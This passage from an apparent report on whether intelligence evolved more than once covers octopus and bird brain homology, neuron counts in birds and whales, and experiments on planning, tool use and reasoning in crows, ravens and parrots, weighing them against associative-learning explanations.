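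Yet octopus and human eyes both detect light with opsins, a family of proteins older than the split between the two lineages. The two animals mostly use different branches of the family, but some cells in the human retina still contain an opsin of the octopus type. Both animals also use the gene PAX6 early in eye development. Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995), in *Induction of ectopic eyes by targeted expression of the eyeless gene in Drosophila*, switched on the fruit fly's version of PAX6 in the parts of larvae that become wings, legs and antennae, and eyes grew there. The mouse version of the gene also produced fly eyes. PAX6 evidently starts eye development, whatever kind of eye the animal builds.

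Biologists call this deep homology, meaning that separately evolved organs use genes or cell types inherited from a common ancestor. Brains show it too. Octopus and human neurons communicate with many of the same chemicals, including glutamate, dopamine and serotonin. According to Elagoz and colleagues, the cells that become neurons also switch on the same family of genes in the same order in octopuses as in other animals with a left and a right side. In *A learning and memory area in the octopus brain manifests a vertebrate-like long-term potentiation*, Hochner, Brown and colleagues (2003) found that connections in the octopus's vertical lobe grow stronger with use, as they do in the mammalian hippocampus, but without the receptor required for the best-known form of this process in mammals.

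The independence of the octopus brain therefore depends partly on what the common ancestor had. Some biologists have argued that it already had a central nerve cord, because flies, segmented worms and vertebrates all use similar genes to lay out their nerve cords. In *Convergent evolution of bilaterian nerve cords*, Martín-Durán, Pang and colleagues (2018) studied several less-studied groups of small marine animals and found that where these genes were active often did not match the layout of the nerve cords. They concluded that central cords evolved several times. If they are right, the ancestor had at most a simple brain, though it passed on the components from which later brains evolved.

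Those components aren't enough to produce intelligence, since clams and earthworms inherited them too. They may still have been necessary, and we can't learn from octopuses whether neurons themselves were unlikely to evolve.

### The dispute about bird brains

The neocortex, the largest part of the human cortex, has six layers. Birds have nothing that looks like it, so for much of the twentieth century neuroanatomists thought that birds act mainly by reflex. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* recounts how that view changed. In the 1960s Harvey Karten, a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began tracing the connections in the brains of pigeons and other birds. He found circuits resembling those of the neocortex in the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a large mass of neurons without obvious layers.

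Mammals and birds have a similar circuit in the pallium. One group of neurons receives signals from the senses through the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. These neurons pass the signals to others that combine them, and a third group sends the result out of the pallium to the rest of the brain. Karten argued in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited this circuit from their common ancestor, and his view dominated the field for decades.

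Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, came to the opposite conclusion by studying embryos. The neocortex develops from the upper part of the embryonic pallium. The DVR develops from a lower part, which in mammals mostly becomes the amygdala and areas that process smell. Puelles reasoned that because the two grow from different places, they are different structures, and their circuits must have evolved separately.

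Each side had evidence that the other found hard to explain. Suzuki and Hirata (2014), in *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, reported that counterparts of layer-specific neocortical genes are active in some types of neuron in the chicken pallium, roughly as Karten's view would predict. But a gene can be active in two cell types that otherwise differ, and until recently researchers could check only a few genes at a time.

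### Same circuit, different cells

Three papers in one February 2025 issue of *Science* used newer methods that can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells.

In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues asked whether the circuits develop in the same way. They injected chick and gecko embryos at several ages with a chemical label that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons that formed around the time of an injection kept the label, so the researchers could later see where they ended up. They compared the results with the known sequence of neuron formation in mice.

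In the mouse neocortex, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form after those in the deeper layers, and the upper-layer neurons that combine signals form last. In the chick's DVR, the receiving neurons form first, and the last neurons to form at that level are not part of the circuit. Birds have a second circuit of the same kind in the hyperpallium, a structure above the DVR that grows from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex. The time at which a neuron formed there had no detectable relation to its later role, even though the shared embryonic origin would predict a closer match to the mouse than in the DVR.

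In geckos, the DVR developed like a chick's, but in the small layered cortex the output neurons seemed to form first, as in mammals. This part of the study used only eight labelled embryos, so the result is tentative. If it is correct, the common ancestor may have had a simple cortex that developed in the mammalian order, and birds later lost that order.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared gene activity in early-forming neurons from chicks and mice, using about 3,000 cells from each species. They pooled the cells and grouped them by similarity. The inhibitory neurons, which damp the activity of other neurons, formed four groups, each with a good mix of chick and mouse cells. The excitatory neurons, which pass signals on and make up the three stages of the circuit, formed six groups. In four of these, more than 85% of the cells came from one species.

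Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found much the same in adult animals. They built an atlas of the chicken pallium (91,829 cells, according to an earlier version of the paper) and compared it with data from mice, lizards and turtles. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neuron types had clear counterparts in the mouse, as did the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory of places. Excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium had mostly diverged.

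There were exceptions in both directions. *Development and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in amniotes* (Zaremba, 2025), the doctoral dissertation behind the atlas, reports that one inhibitory cell type is common throughout the chicken pallium but occurs mainly in the amygdala in mammals. Bird circuits may therefore contain a kind of neuron that the neocortex lacks. Conversely, excitatory neurons in the mesopallium, a part of the DVR, closely resembled neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex. This gives Karten's view little support, because mesopallial neurons combine signals and so, on his view, should resemble neurons in the upper layers.

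*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) compares DNA instead of gene activity. Each type of cell switches on its genes using stretches of DNA called enhancers, which contain short sequences that particular proteins recognise. The researchers trained neural networks to identify a cell's type from its enhancers alone. They could then use a network trained on mouse or human brains to predict the type of a chicken cell. If the prediction is right, the two species probably still use similar regulatory sequences for that type of cell.

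The test worked well for inhibitory neurons and for cells other than neurons. For excitatory neurons the similarity varied, and the clearest match was again between the mesopallium and the deep layers of the neocortex. A 2024 version of the study also matched the neocortex's upper layers to neurons in the hyperpallium and the nidopallium, another part of the DVR. That match is less secure because Zaremba found no chicken counterpart of the neurons in the top two of these layers.

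The three studies agree that birds and mammals share most of their inhibitory neurons and that the excitatory neurons in their similar circuits are mostly different. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because Fernando García-Moreno of the Achucarro Basque Center for Neuroscience was a senior author of both the developmental study and the atlas.

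### What the papers settled

Specialists still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was right. According to Quanta Magazine, Maria Tosches, who studies vertebrate brain development at Columbia University, thinks Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thinks the results fit Karten's ideas better, though they should partly please Puelles. García-Moreno said both were right.

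Much of this disagreement is about what makes two circuits the same. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that a circuit inherited from a common ancestor should still develop as it did in that ancestor. The cerebellum offers some support, because its neurons form in the same order in birds, reptiles and mammals. But they acknowledge that their methods can't rule out that the common ancestor already had the circuit and selection preserved it while the steps that build it changed. They consider this less likely, partly because nobody has found such a circuit in amphibians and an early report of one in fish did not hold up.

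The atlas gives another reason to doubt that similar neurons must share an origin. Zaremba and colleagues found that neurons in the chicken's hyperpallium and nidopallium start out in different parts of the embryo and become alike late in development. If neurons can converge within one bird, they can presumably do so between a bird and a mammal. The evidence now favours the view that the circuits evolved separately, though not overwhelmingly.

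In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who co-wrote the developmental study, compares the result to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison is apt, but it also limits how independent the two origins can be considered, because birds and bats both started with forelimbs. Birds and mammals likewise started with a pallium, a thalamus that supplied it with signals, and a stock of inhibitory neurons.

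These papers are also limited evidence about intelligence. They concern circuits that process sight, touch and sound in chickens, and Zaremba points out that chickens are far from the cleverest birds. Geckos have such circuits too. Even if Karten was right that the common ancestor had the circuit, that ancestor was presumably no cleverer than a lizard, so crows and primates would still have evolved their advanced abilities separately, though from a better start. The dispute therefore matters more for what birds can show about the evolution of useful circuits than for what they show about the step from a lizard's abilities to a crow's.

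### Crows and parrots

Crows differ from chickens most obviously in how many neurons they have. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) counted the neurons of 28 bird species. They dissolved brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, stained the ones from neurons and counted those in small samples. A raven's brain weighs about 14 g and has roughly 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium. A blue-and-yellow macaw's weighs about 21 g and has 1.9 billion. A rhesus monkey's brain is several times heavier than either and has about 1.7 billion neurons in the cortex. On average, parrots and songbirds had twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight.

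Having this many neurons explains how such small brains could support complex behaviour, but the total isn't all that matters. *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (Ströckens, Neves and colleagues, 2022) found that ostriches, which aren't considered especially clever, have about as many neurons in the pallium as crows do. But crows and their relatives had about twice as many as ostriches in the mesopallium and nidopallium, the regions that combine information from different senses.

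Parrots and corvids both have very large numbers of neurons, and both inherited the same basic bird pallium. They may count as one origin of advanced cognition rather than two, because their last common ancestor lived after the split from chickens and ducks and could have passed on many traits that chickens lack.

In *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (2022), Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues combined neuron counts from reptiles, birds and mammals. They found that as few as four major changes in the relation between brain size and neuron number could account for the main differences. One was a rise in neuron density in the core landbirds, a group that includes parrots, songbirds, hawks and woodpeckers. If this reconstruction is right, crows and parrots inherited their densely packed forebrains from the same ancestor.

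Other evidence points to two origins. Hawks, woodpeckers and thousands of small songbirds also descend from the early core landbirds, and few are known for problem-solving like that of crows and parrots. If the common ancestor had such abilities, most of its descendants must have lost them. Corvids also evolved larger bodies and brains, while parrots mainly became smaller, as the previous section described.

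The wiring also differs. Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, Iwaniuk and Wylie (2018), in *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, found that a midbrain nucleus linking the pallium to the cerebellum is much larger in parrots than in other birds, including corvids. Primates have an enlarged pathway that does a similar job through a different nucleus.

This report counts an origin each time advanced cognition evolved separately from an ancestor without it. By that definition, crows and parrots are probably two origins, but they began from nearly the same starting point. If the dense landbird forebrain was the difficult part, it evolved only once, and counting both groups in full would exaggerate the evidence.

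### Dolphins and whales

The dolphin cortex as a whole is homologous to ours and has the same general kinds of neuron, but it has changed since the two lineages split. It is thin and very heavily folded, and it lacks a distinct fourth layer, which in other mammals receives most of the signals from the thalamus. Because these are changes to an inherited structure, dolphins, like elephants, are evidence only that the mammalian brain can be enlarged in more than one lineage.

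Estimates of how much the neocortex was enlarged depend on which neuron counts one accepts. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large member of the dolphin family, has 37.2 billion neurons in its neocortex. That is more than any estimate for humans. Eriksen and Pakkenberg (2007), in *Total neocortical cell number in the mysticete brain*, had estimated 12.8 billion for the minke whale, a baleen whale. Both teams counted neurons in samples from thin slices of tissue and scaled up the result.

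Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014), in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, dissolved the brains of pigs, antelopes and other hoofed relatives of whales and worked out how the number of neurons rises with the size of the cortex. If whales follow the same rule, even the largest whale cortex should have fewer neurons than a human one, which contradicts the pilot whale figure. That figure is stronger evidence than an extrapolation from much smaller brains because it comes from actual whales. But in a cortex that size, a small sampling error would put the count off by billions of neurons.

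The table gives approximate counts, and those made by different methods are only roughly comparable.

| Animal | Part counted | Neurons (billions) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common octopus | Whole nervous system | 0.5 | Tissue slices |
| Raven | Pallium | 1.2 | Dissolved tissue |
| Rhesus monkey | Cortex | 1.7 | Dissolved tissue |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | Pallium | 1.9 | Dissolved tissue |
| Minke whale | Neocortex | 12.8 | Tissue slices |
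| Human | Cortex | 16 | Dissolved tissue |
| Human | Neocortex | 19 to 23 | Tissue slices |
| Long-finned pilot whale | Neocortex | 37 | Tissue slices |

A deeper disagreement is whether whales evolved large brains for thinking at all. The neuroscientist Paul Manger proposed in *An examination of cetacean brain structure* (2006) that whales' brains grew large to produce heat. Water draws heat from the body quickly, and brains work badly when cold. Manger pointed out that the whale cortex has few neurons for its volume and many glia, the cells that support neurons, and he argued that the glia help produce heat. He also linked the growth of whale brains to periods when the oceans cooled. He thought the structure of the cortex gave little reason to expect unusual intelligence.

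In *A claim in search of evidence*, Marino, Butti and colleagues (2008) replied that the fossil record did not fit the proposed timing, that a high ratio of glia to neurons is normal in a brain of that size, and that Manger had mistaken an unfamiliar kind of cortex for a simple one. They also objected that he had dismissed a large body of research on what dolphins can do.

Later work supports each side on a different point. Waugh and Thewissen's earlier date for the first rise in relative brain size puts it before the cooling that was supposed to explain it. But Manger, Patzke and colleagues (2021) found in *Amplification of potential thermogenetic mechanisms in cetacean brains compared to artiodactyl brains* that a protein associated with heat production occurs in a much larger share of cortical neurons in whales and dolphins than in hoofed mammals. This makes it more plausible that whale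 brains produce extra heat, but it doesn't show that they became large for that reason. An animal that already had a large brain would also need to keep it warm in cold water.

Even if Manger is right about why dolphins' brains grew, dolphins could still use them for complex cognition. But brain size would then be weak evidence that they had evolved such cognition, and even weaker evidence of when, so the case for counting dolphins would have to depend on their behaviour.

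## Experiments with crows, ravens and parrots

Neuron counts suggest that crows and parrots have brains capable of complex cognition. Researchers test how the birds use those brains by giving them problems to solve. Laboratory tests have an advantage over observing birds in the wild, because an experimenter knows much of what a bird has practised and can give it a problem it has never seen.

### How to tell reasoning from habit

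The usual alternative explanation to reasoning is associative learning, in which an animal learns which stimuli and actions lead to rewards. A dog that salivates at a bell has linked the bell with food, and a rat that presses a lever has linked the action with food. Lind (2018) points out in *What can associative learning do for planning?* that most animals can learn in both ways, so the last common ancestor of birds and mammals probably could too. A crow that solves a puzzle by associative learning alone is therefore only weak evidence that crows evolved an unusual ability separately from us.

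Experimenters have several ways to check whether such learning is enough to explain a bird's success. They look at the first trial, before the bird has been rewarded for the right answer. They change the materials, because a bird that has memorised what to do with a stick may fail with a straw. They add trials in which the clever-looking action is useless, to see whether the bird does it anyway. They also offer wrong options that have earned the bird as much food as the right one, so that a preference for rewarded objects can't lead it to the answer.

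No set of controls is complete, because every bird has some past experience, and ruling out the simplest form of associative learning may not rule out more complex forms. But association doesn't explain everything. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) reviews evidence that chicks with no relevant experience can detour around a barrier to reach something they want. Chicks are not especially clever birds, so an ability can go beyond association and still be too widespread to count as an independent origin of advanced cognition.

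### Ravens that save tools for later

In the best-known planning experiment, *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested five hand-raised ravens. They chose tool use and bartering because wild ravens don't habitually use tools and nobody has seen them barter. Wild ravens do hide food, so success in a test that involved hiding food might have shown only a specialised instinct.

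The ravens learned to use a stone to get food from a box, and to trade a token to a person for food. Four birds did each task. Before the first test, each bird saw the box or the person but didn't have the object it needed. An hour later, in a different place, it could choose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the person came back 15 minutes later.

On the first trial of each task, all the birds chose the useful object, for eight correct choices out of eight. Choosing at random among four objects would produce this result about once in 65,000 attempts. In six of the eight cases the bird also used the object successfully. The ravens went on to choose the token 143 times out of 144. After a 17-hour overnight delay, they chose and used the right object in 89% of tool trials and 96% of token trials.

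In another experiment, the tray also held a small piece of food. The ravens chose the tool or token over the food in about 73% of trials and otherwise ate the food. When the box or person was available immediately, they chose the tool or token every time. Kabadayi and Osvath took this difference as evidence that the ravens considered how long they would have to wait for the reward. One female worked out how to open the box without the stone, so she took no further part in the tool experiments.

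The psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Alex Taylor gave a simpler explanation in Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?* (2017). The ravens might have come to like the stone because it had led to good food. The eight correct first choices are strong evidence against random picking, but not against a learned preference, which could have formed in training. Each bird in the bartering task had already made 35 rewarded exchanges with the token, and the ravens could also have learned that the other objects were useless. Redshaw suggested destroying the box in front of the birds to see whether they still took the tool.

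Lind turned the objection into a model. Suppose a bird sees something, acts, and then meets something else. The model keeps two running estimates, *v* for the value of that action in that situation and *w* for the acquired value of the thing it first saw. After each step, both move part of the way towards the value of whatever came next:

- Δ*v* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)
- Δ*w* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

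Here *u*′ is the inborn value of what came next, *w*′ is its acquired value, and *α* is the speed of learning. Lind set *α* to 0.2 and the value of the good food to 6. If the stone and the box start with no acquired value, and we ignore the model's small penalty for acting, the box's value rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 the first time the bird gets food from it. The next time, the stone leads to a box that already has value, so the stone's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. With enough repetition both values approach 6, and the bird will pick up the stone even though it isn't food.

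The model's apparent self-control arises in the same way. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e*<sup>*v*</sup>, and Lind gave the small piece of food a value of 2. If taking the stone has a value of 6, the simulated bird is *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, times as likely to take the stone as the food. Lind's simulated ravens matched much of the real ravens' behavior, including their perfect scores when there was no delay. A simpler version without *w* failed, so evidence against the simplest kind of associative learning isn't enough to establish planning.

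Nobody had measured how much the ravens preferred one food to the other, however, so Lind had to choose those values for the model. The simulated birds did worse than the real ones in the tool task. In the token task they almost never took the small piece of food, whereas the real ravens took it in 15 of 56 trials. The model is good evidence that a raven could pass most of these tests without imagining the future, but much weaker evidence about how ravens actually pass them.

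Part of the dispute is about the word "planning". *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018) defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal can't currently sense, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind observes that the model meets this definition although it can't simulate different outcomes.

Lind's model also reproduced the results of an experiment in which bonobos and orangutans saved tools. If the model is right, the ravens may still match the apes, but that would be weaker evidence of advanced cognition. This explanation must also account for monkeys, which can certainly learn by association but, according to Kabadayi and Osvath, fail such tasks.

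### A stricter test of planning

Markus Böckle, a psychologist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the raven study was clear evidence of flexible planning. He and Taylor later joined other researchers from both sides of the debate to run a test they had publicly registered in advance. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, designed it so that a general liking for rewarded tools would not help. They cite an earlier study in which children under five chose at random between two rewarded objects, even though they remembered which problem they had seen. A test with only one valuable object can therefore make a child or a bird look more foresighted than it is.

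The crows learned to use a stick in a tube, a stone on a collapsing platform and a hook in a food dispenser. They then learned a routine in which a crow saw the baited tube, waited five minutes in another compartment, and chose one object from a box that held all three tools, a ball and some food. Ten minutes later it could go back to the tube. In the test, the crow saw the platform or the dispenser instead, so the right tool was the stone or the hook, depending on the trial, and never the stick, which had earned the most food during the routine.

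Nine wild-caught crows began training and four reached the test. Three chose correctly in 9, 7 and 7 of ten trials, and the fourth in 3. Random choice among the five objects would produce about 2 correct choices. The crows never picked the ball or the food, so random choice among the three tools is a fairer baseline. A crow choosing that way would score 7 or more only about 2% of the time.

This is better evidence than the raven study, because a crow that simply took its most valuable tool would have failed. But a crow could still have passed without imagining the future. Seeing the platform could have reminded it of the stone, and it could have remembered that link for five minutes. The two problems also alternated, so a crow that avoided whichever tool had just worked would have scored well. Boeckle and colleagues acknowledge they can't completely rule out associative learning, and they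 suggest destroying the apparatus in view of the crow as a further control.

*Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) reviews how people and animals think about time. It argues that parts of this ability probably evolved under similar pressures in different species, but leaves open how they evolved.

### Betty's hook and other tools

In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight piece of garden wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Nobody knew of wild crows bending their tools, so her hook looked like an invention, and it became a textbook example of animal intelligence.

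*Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) reports on 18 wild-caught crows that made 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten of the crows bent the stems, and one wedged them into holes and pulled them sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. Betty had grown up in the wild before her capture, so she may have been following a routine that her species already had. Rutz and colleagues don't rule out that she partly understood what she was doing. They say the original result would have been easier to interpret with a simple control, a task that didn't require a bent wire.

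Birds that do not naturally make hooks provide better evidence. Rutz and colleagues thought the strongest case was the rook, a crow that has bent wire into hooks in captivity but does not use foraging tools in the wild. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* (2017) describes similar behaviour in Goffin's cockatoos, small parrots from Indonesia. It also notes that human children generally fail at hook-bending until the age of five, and most succeed only at about eight.

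New Caledonian crows have also made tools that aren't known from the wild. Von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018), in *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, gave eight wild-caught crows a box with food inside and pieces that were each too short to reach the food. Some pieces were hollow, so others could fit into them. Four of the crows joined two pieces into a longer tool after handling them for four to six minutes. One, called Mango, later made tools from three or four pieces when two weren't enough.

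The crows could have discovered this by chance while poking a stick into a hollow piece in search of food, as they do with holes in wood. The researchers thought this unlikely, because the birds pushed the pieces together slowly and firmly, then carried the result to the box. They also ran a control that Betty's experiment had lacked. The four crows used a joined tool first in 79% of trials when the food was far away, but in 29% when a single piece could reach it. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the birds, though it was in the same direction for all four. This is good evidence that the crows made the tool because they needed it. It is much less clear whether they pictured the tool before they first made one, and von Bayern and colleagues call the underlying process opaque.

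### Using one tool to get another

Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) showed in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* that crows can use up to three tools in sequence to reach food. But a crow that can see every part of such a problem may be able to solve it one step at a time, without planning.

In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) used wooden screens to stop crows from seeing one part of a problem while at another. In one version, a crow had to use a stick to pull a stone from a tube, ignore a second stick elsewhere, and carry the stone to a platform to release meat. Seven of the 11 crows that began with this version reached the standard of 16 correct trials out of 20 within 40 trials, and an eighth took 43.

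A crow could pass by always fetching the tool it didn't have, so Gruber and colleagues mixed in trials where the crow already held the stone it needed and should go straight to the meat. Three of eight crows mastered the mixed trials within 60 trials, and a fourth needed 69. In the last experiment, three crows had to choose between two kinds of apparatus that held the same tool. All three succeeded quickly when they started with a stick, but none succeeded within 20 trials when they started with a stone.

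Gruber and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they call them conclusive evidence that the crows planned several steps ahead. In training, sticks had always worked in tubes and stones on platforms, and the crows had received food for using a stone on a baited platform. A crow that remembered where everything was and followed its strongest association at each step could do quite well. Because the stages were hidden, the experiment is still good evidence that crows can remember where each tool is and act on that memory.

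Taylor, who also took part in this experiment, does not think crows understand tools as people do. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews growing evidence that New Caledonian crows cannot reason about causes they cannot see.

New Caledonian crows may also be predisposed to use tools. Simple stick use occurs throughout the species, although the crows probably have to learn some tool designs. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a December 2025 review, notes that captive adults used sticks well but did not make the species' more elaborate leaf tools when given the leaves.

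Goffin's cockatoos are useful for comparison because they do not routinely use tools. In *Flexible tool set transport in Goffin's cockatoos*, Osuna-Mascaró and colleagues (2023) put a cashew behind a paper membrane in a box. A bird had to punch through the membrane with a short, pointed stick and then fish the cashew out with a longer, flexible one. Seven of ten cockatoos worked this out, two of them within 35 seconds of their first attempt.

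The researchers then made some birds climb or fly to the box with their tools, and left the membrane out in some trials. Several birds slotted one tool into the other and carried both together. Most tended to take both tools when the membrane was there and one when it wasn't, although a male named Figaro carried both nearly every time. The birds had already practised with both kinds of box, so they could have learned to link the look of each box with the tools it needed. Learning is a weaker explanation for the two birds that solved the original problem in seconds, though they had plenty of experience with other puzzles.

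### Alex the parrot and the kea

The psychologist Irene Pepperberg studied whether an African grey parrot named Alex could use words as symbols. Alex learned spoken English labels for dozens of objects, and for colours, shapes and small numbers. When Pepperberg began the work, a reviewer of her grant proposal asked what she had been smoking. Rössler and Auersperg (2022) tell this story in *Recent developments in parrot cognition* to show how much attitudes have changed.

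In Pepperberg's *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot* (1987), a trainer showed Alex two objects and asked either "What's same?" or "What's different?" The correct answer was a category, such as colour or shape, not a particular colour. Alex was right about four times in five, including with objects he had never seen. Guessing among the three categories would have made him right one time in three. To avoid giving away the answers unintentionally, the main trainer sat facing away from the objects and repeated aloud what she heard Alex say. The results are hard to explain as memorised answers to particular objects, but they come from a single bird with years of intensive training.

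In *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) tested six kea, large parrots from New Zealand. The kea learned that a black token earned food and an orange one did not. An experimenter then took a token from each of two clear jars, keeping one hidden in each hand, and the kea chose a hand. They favoured the hand that had drawn from the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens. When a barrier blocked off the lower part of each jar, they based their choice on the tokens above it. They also favoured a person who had previously tended to pick out black tokens.

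Bastos and Taylor concluded that kea can combine knowledge about quantities, physical barriers and people. In some trials the jars held equal numbers of black tokens, and in others equal numbers of orange ones, so a kea could not have succeeded by tracking only one colour. It could have succeeded by both preferring black and avoiding orange, without any idea of proportion. That strategy would not explain the results with the barrier or the biased person as easily, which makes those results the more interesting part of the study.

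A similar claim about crows is disputed. Johnston, Brecht and Nieder (2023), in *Crows flexibly apply statistical inferences based on previous experience*, taught two crows that different images led to food with probabilities from 10% to 90%, and let them choose between pairs of images. The crows usually chose the image more likely to lead to food. George, Dwyer and colleagues (2024), in *Apparent statistical inference in crows may reflect simple reinforcement learning*, reply that the crows may simply have learned a value for each image from past rewards. This explanation fits the crow experiment better than the kea one, because the crows had long experience with every image, while the kea had to judge jars by looking at them.

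### Brackets, counted calls and shapes

Johnston, Brecht and Nieder's study came from Andreas Nieder's laboratory at the University of Tübingen, which has also tested carrion crows on abilities that some researchers consider uniquely human. One is recursion, which means placing a structure inside another of the same kind. In "the crow the cat chased flew away", for example, the clause "the cat chased" sits inside another clause. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022), Liao, Brecht and colleagues trained two crows to peck brackets on a screen in nested order, such as { ( ) }, and then gave them new combinations. The crows produced nested orders in about 40% of trials. Young children had performed similarly in an earlier study, and monkeys had needed more training than the crows.

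Four brackets can appear in 24 orders, and only two of these are nested, so 40% is far above chance. But a bird that has learned to peck both opening brackets first and both closing ones last has only four orders left, and two of those are nested. *Associative learning accounts for recursive-structure generation in crows* (Rey and Fagot, 2023) argues that simpler learning could explain the rest of the crows' success. For example, a crow might peck the two opening brackets, then the partner of the one it pecked last, and finally the remaining bracket. This would always produce a nested order, even if the crow did not represent one pair as inside the other. Longer sequences are a better test, as long as the crow has not already learned the links between neighbouring brackets.

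The evidence on counting is harder to explain away. Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2024), in *Crows "count" the number of self-generated vocalizations*, trained three crows to give between one and four calls in response to particular images and sounds, then peck a key when they had finished. The crows performed well above chance, and their errors were usually off by one. The sound of the first call also predicted how many would follow, which suggests that the crow had settled on a number before it started. Training can explain why a crow linked an image with a number of calls, but the crow still needed some internal way of keeping track of that number.

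In *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025) showed two crows six shapes at a time and rewarded them for pecking the odd one out. After training with other shapes, the crows could pick out a four-sided figure that differed from the rest. They did better when the other figures were regular, like squares, than when they were irregular. Baboons had not shown this advantage in an earlier experiment. The result is good evidence that crows are sensitive to properties such as right angles and equal sides, but weaker evidence that they have a concept of geometry, because a visual system that responds strongly to symmetry might be enough to produce it.

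### Breadth and self-control

A bird that is good at one task might have a narrow specialisation, so it is useful to test the same birds on many tasks. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted a set of tests made for primates and gave them to eight hand-raised ravens at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age. The tests covered quantities, cause and effect, communication, learning from others and memory for places. By four months the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans in most areas, though not in spatial tasks.

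Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2019) gave much the same tests to four species of parrot, in *Primate cognition test battery in parrots*, and most of the parrots' scores were near chance. Parrots match corvids in many other experiments, so they are unlikely to be so much less able than four-month-old ravens. The results more likely depend on how well the tests suited the birds and how used the birds were to people and objects. The same doubt applies to the ravens' good scores, because Pika and colleagues adapted the tests for ravens and compared the results with those of apes that had taken a different version.

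A bird's measured self-control can depend heavily on the task. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) found studies of birds waiting for a better reward in only eight species of corvid and parrot, and the studies used several different methods. Rössler and Auersperg report that the results for African grey parrots vary greatly. When food piled up in front of them until they started eating, the parrots waited two or three seconds. When a rotating disc slowly brought better food within reach, they waited up to 50 seconds. A parrot named Griffin, who knew the word "wait" and had tokens in front of him instead of nuts, sometimes waited 15 minutes.

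Rössler and Auersperg also describe a study in which four species of parrot could take food now or a token to exchange for food later. When both options were worth the same, about half of the African greys took the token anyway. These birds may have come to like the token or the act of trading, as Redshaw and Taylor suspected of the ravens.

Eight birds took part in both experiments with New Caledonian crows, so readers can follow individuals from one task to another. The first column below gives results for the mixed task, in which a crow sometimes had to fetch a second tool and sometimes already held the right one.

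| Crow | Fetching tools (Gruber and colleagues) | Planning (Boeckle and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Solved in 25 trials | 9 of 10 correct |
| Triton | Solved in 39 trials | 7 of 10 correct |
| Mars | Solved in 26 trials | Did not learn the routine |
| Mercury | Solved in 69 trials | Did not complete tool training |
| Uranus | Not solved | 7 of 10 correct |
| Saturn | Not solved | 3 of 10 correct |
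| Venus | Not solved | Did not learn the routine |
| Io | Not solved | Did not complete tool training |

Neptune and Triton did well in both tasks. Mars and Mercury solved the first task but never reached the planning test, while Uranus failed the first task but passed the planning test. Saturn failed both, despite scoring 20 out of 20 on an earlier, simpler tool-fetching problem. Two of the four crows that solved the first task passed the planning test, compared with one of the four that did not. With so few birds, these results are compatible with a strong general ability or with none. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) argues more broadly that a species that excels at one cognitive skill may be poor at another.

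### Small samples and few laboratories

Most of these experiments involved fewer than a dozen birds. When four of eight crows make a compound tool, the share of all such crows that would do so could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Böckle wondered whether the five ravens in the planning study were geniuses among ravens. Many of the birds had also grown up with people or taken part in years of experiments. This experience may make them calmer and more willing to try things, but it can also teach them much they would never learn in the wild.

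How much a small sample matters depends on the claim. One bird may be enough to show that a crow's brain can support an ability, provided that its performance is reliable and the rival explanations fail. Two crows that each complete thousands of trials can give strong evidence about those two crows. Small samples are much worse for comparing species or finding out whether an ability is typical. The argument from convergence relies mostly on claims about what a brain can support, so associative learning, as a rival explanation, is a more serious problem for it than sample size.

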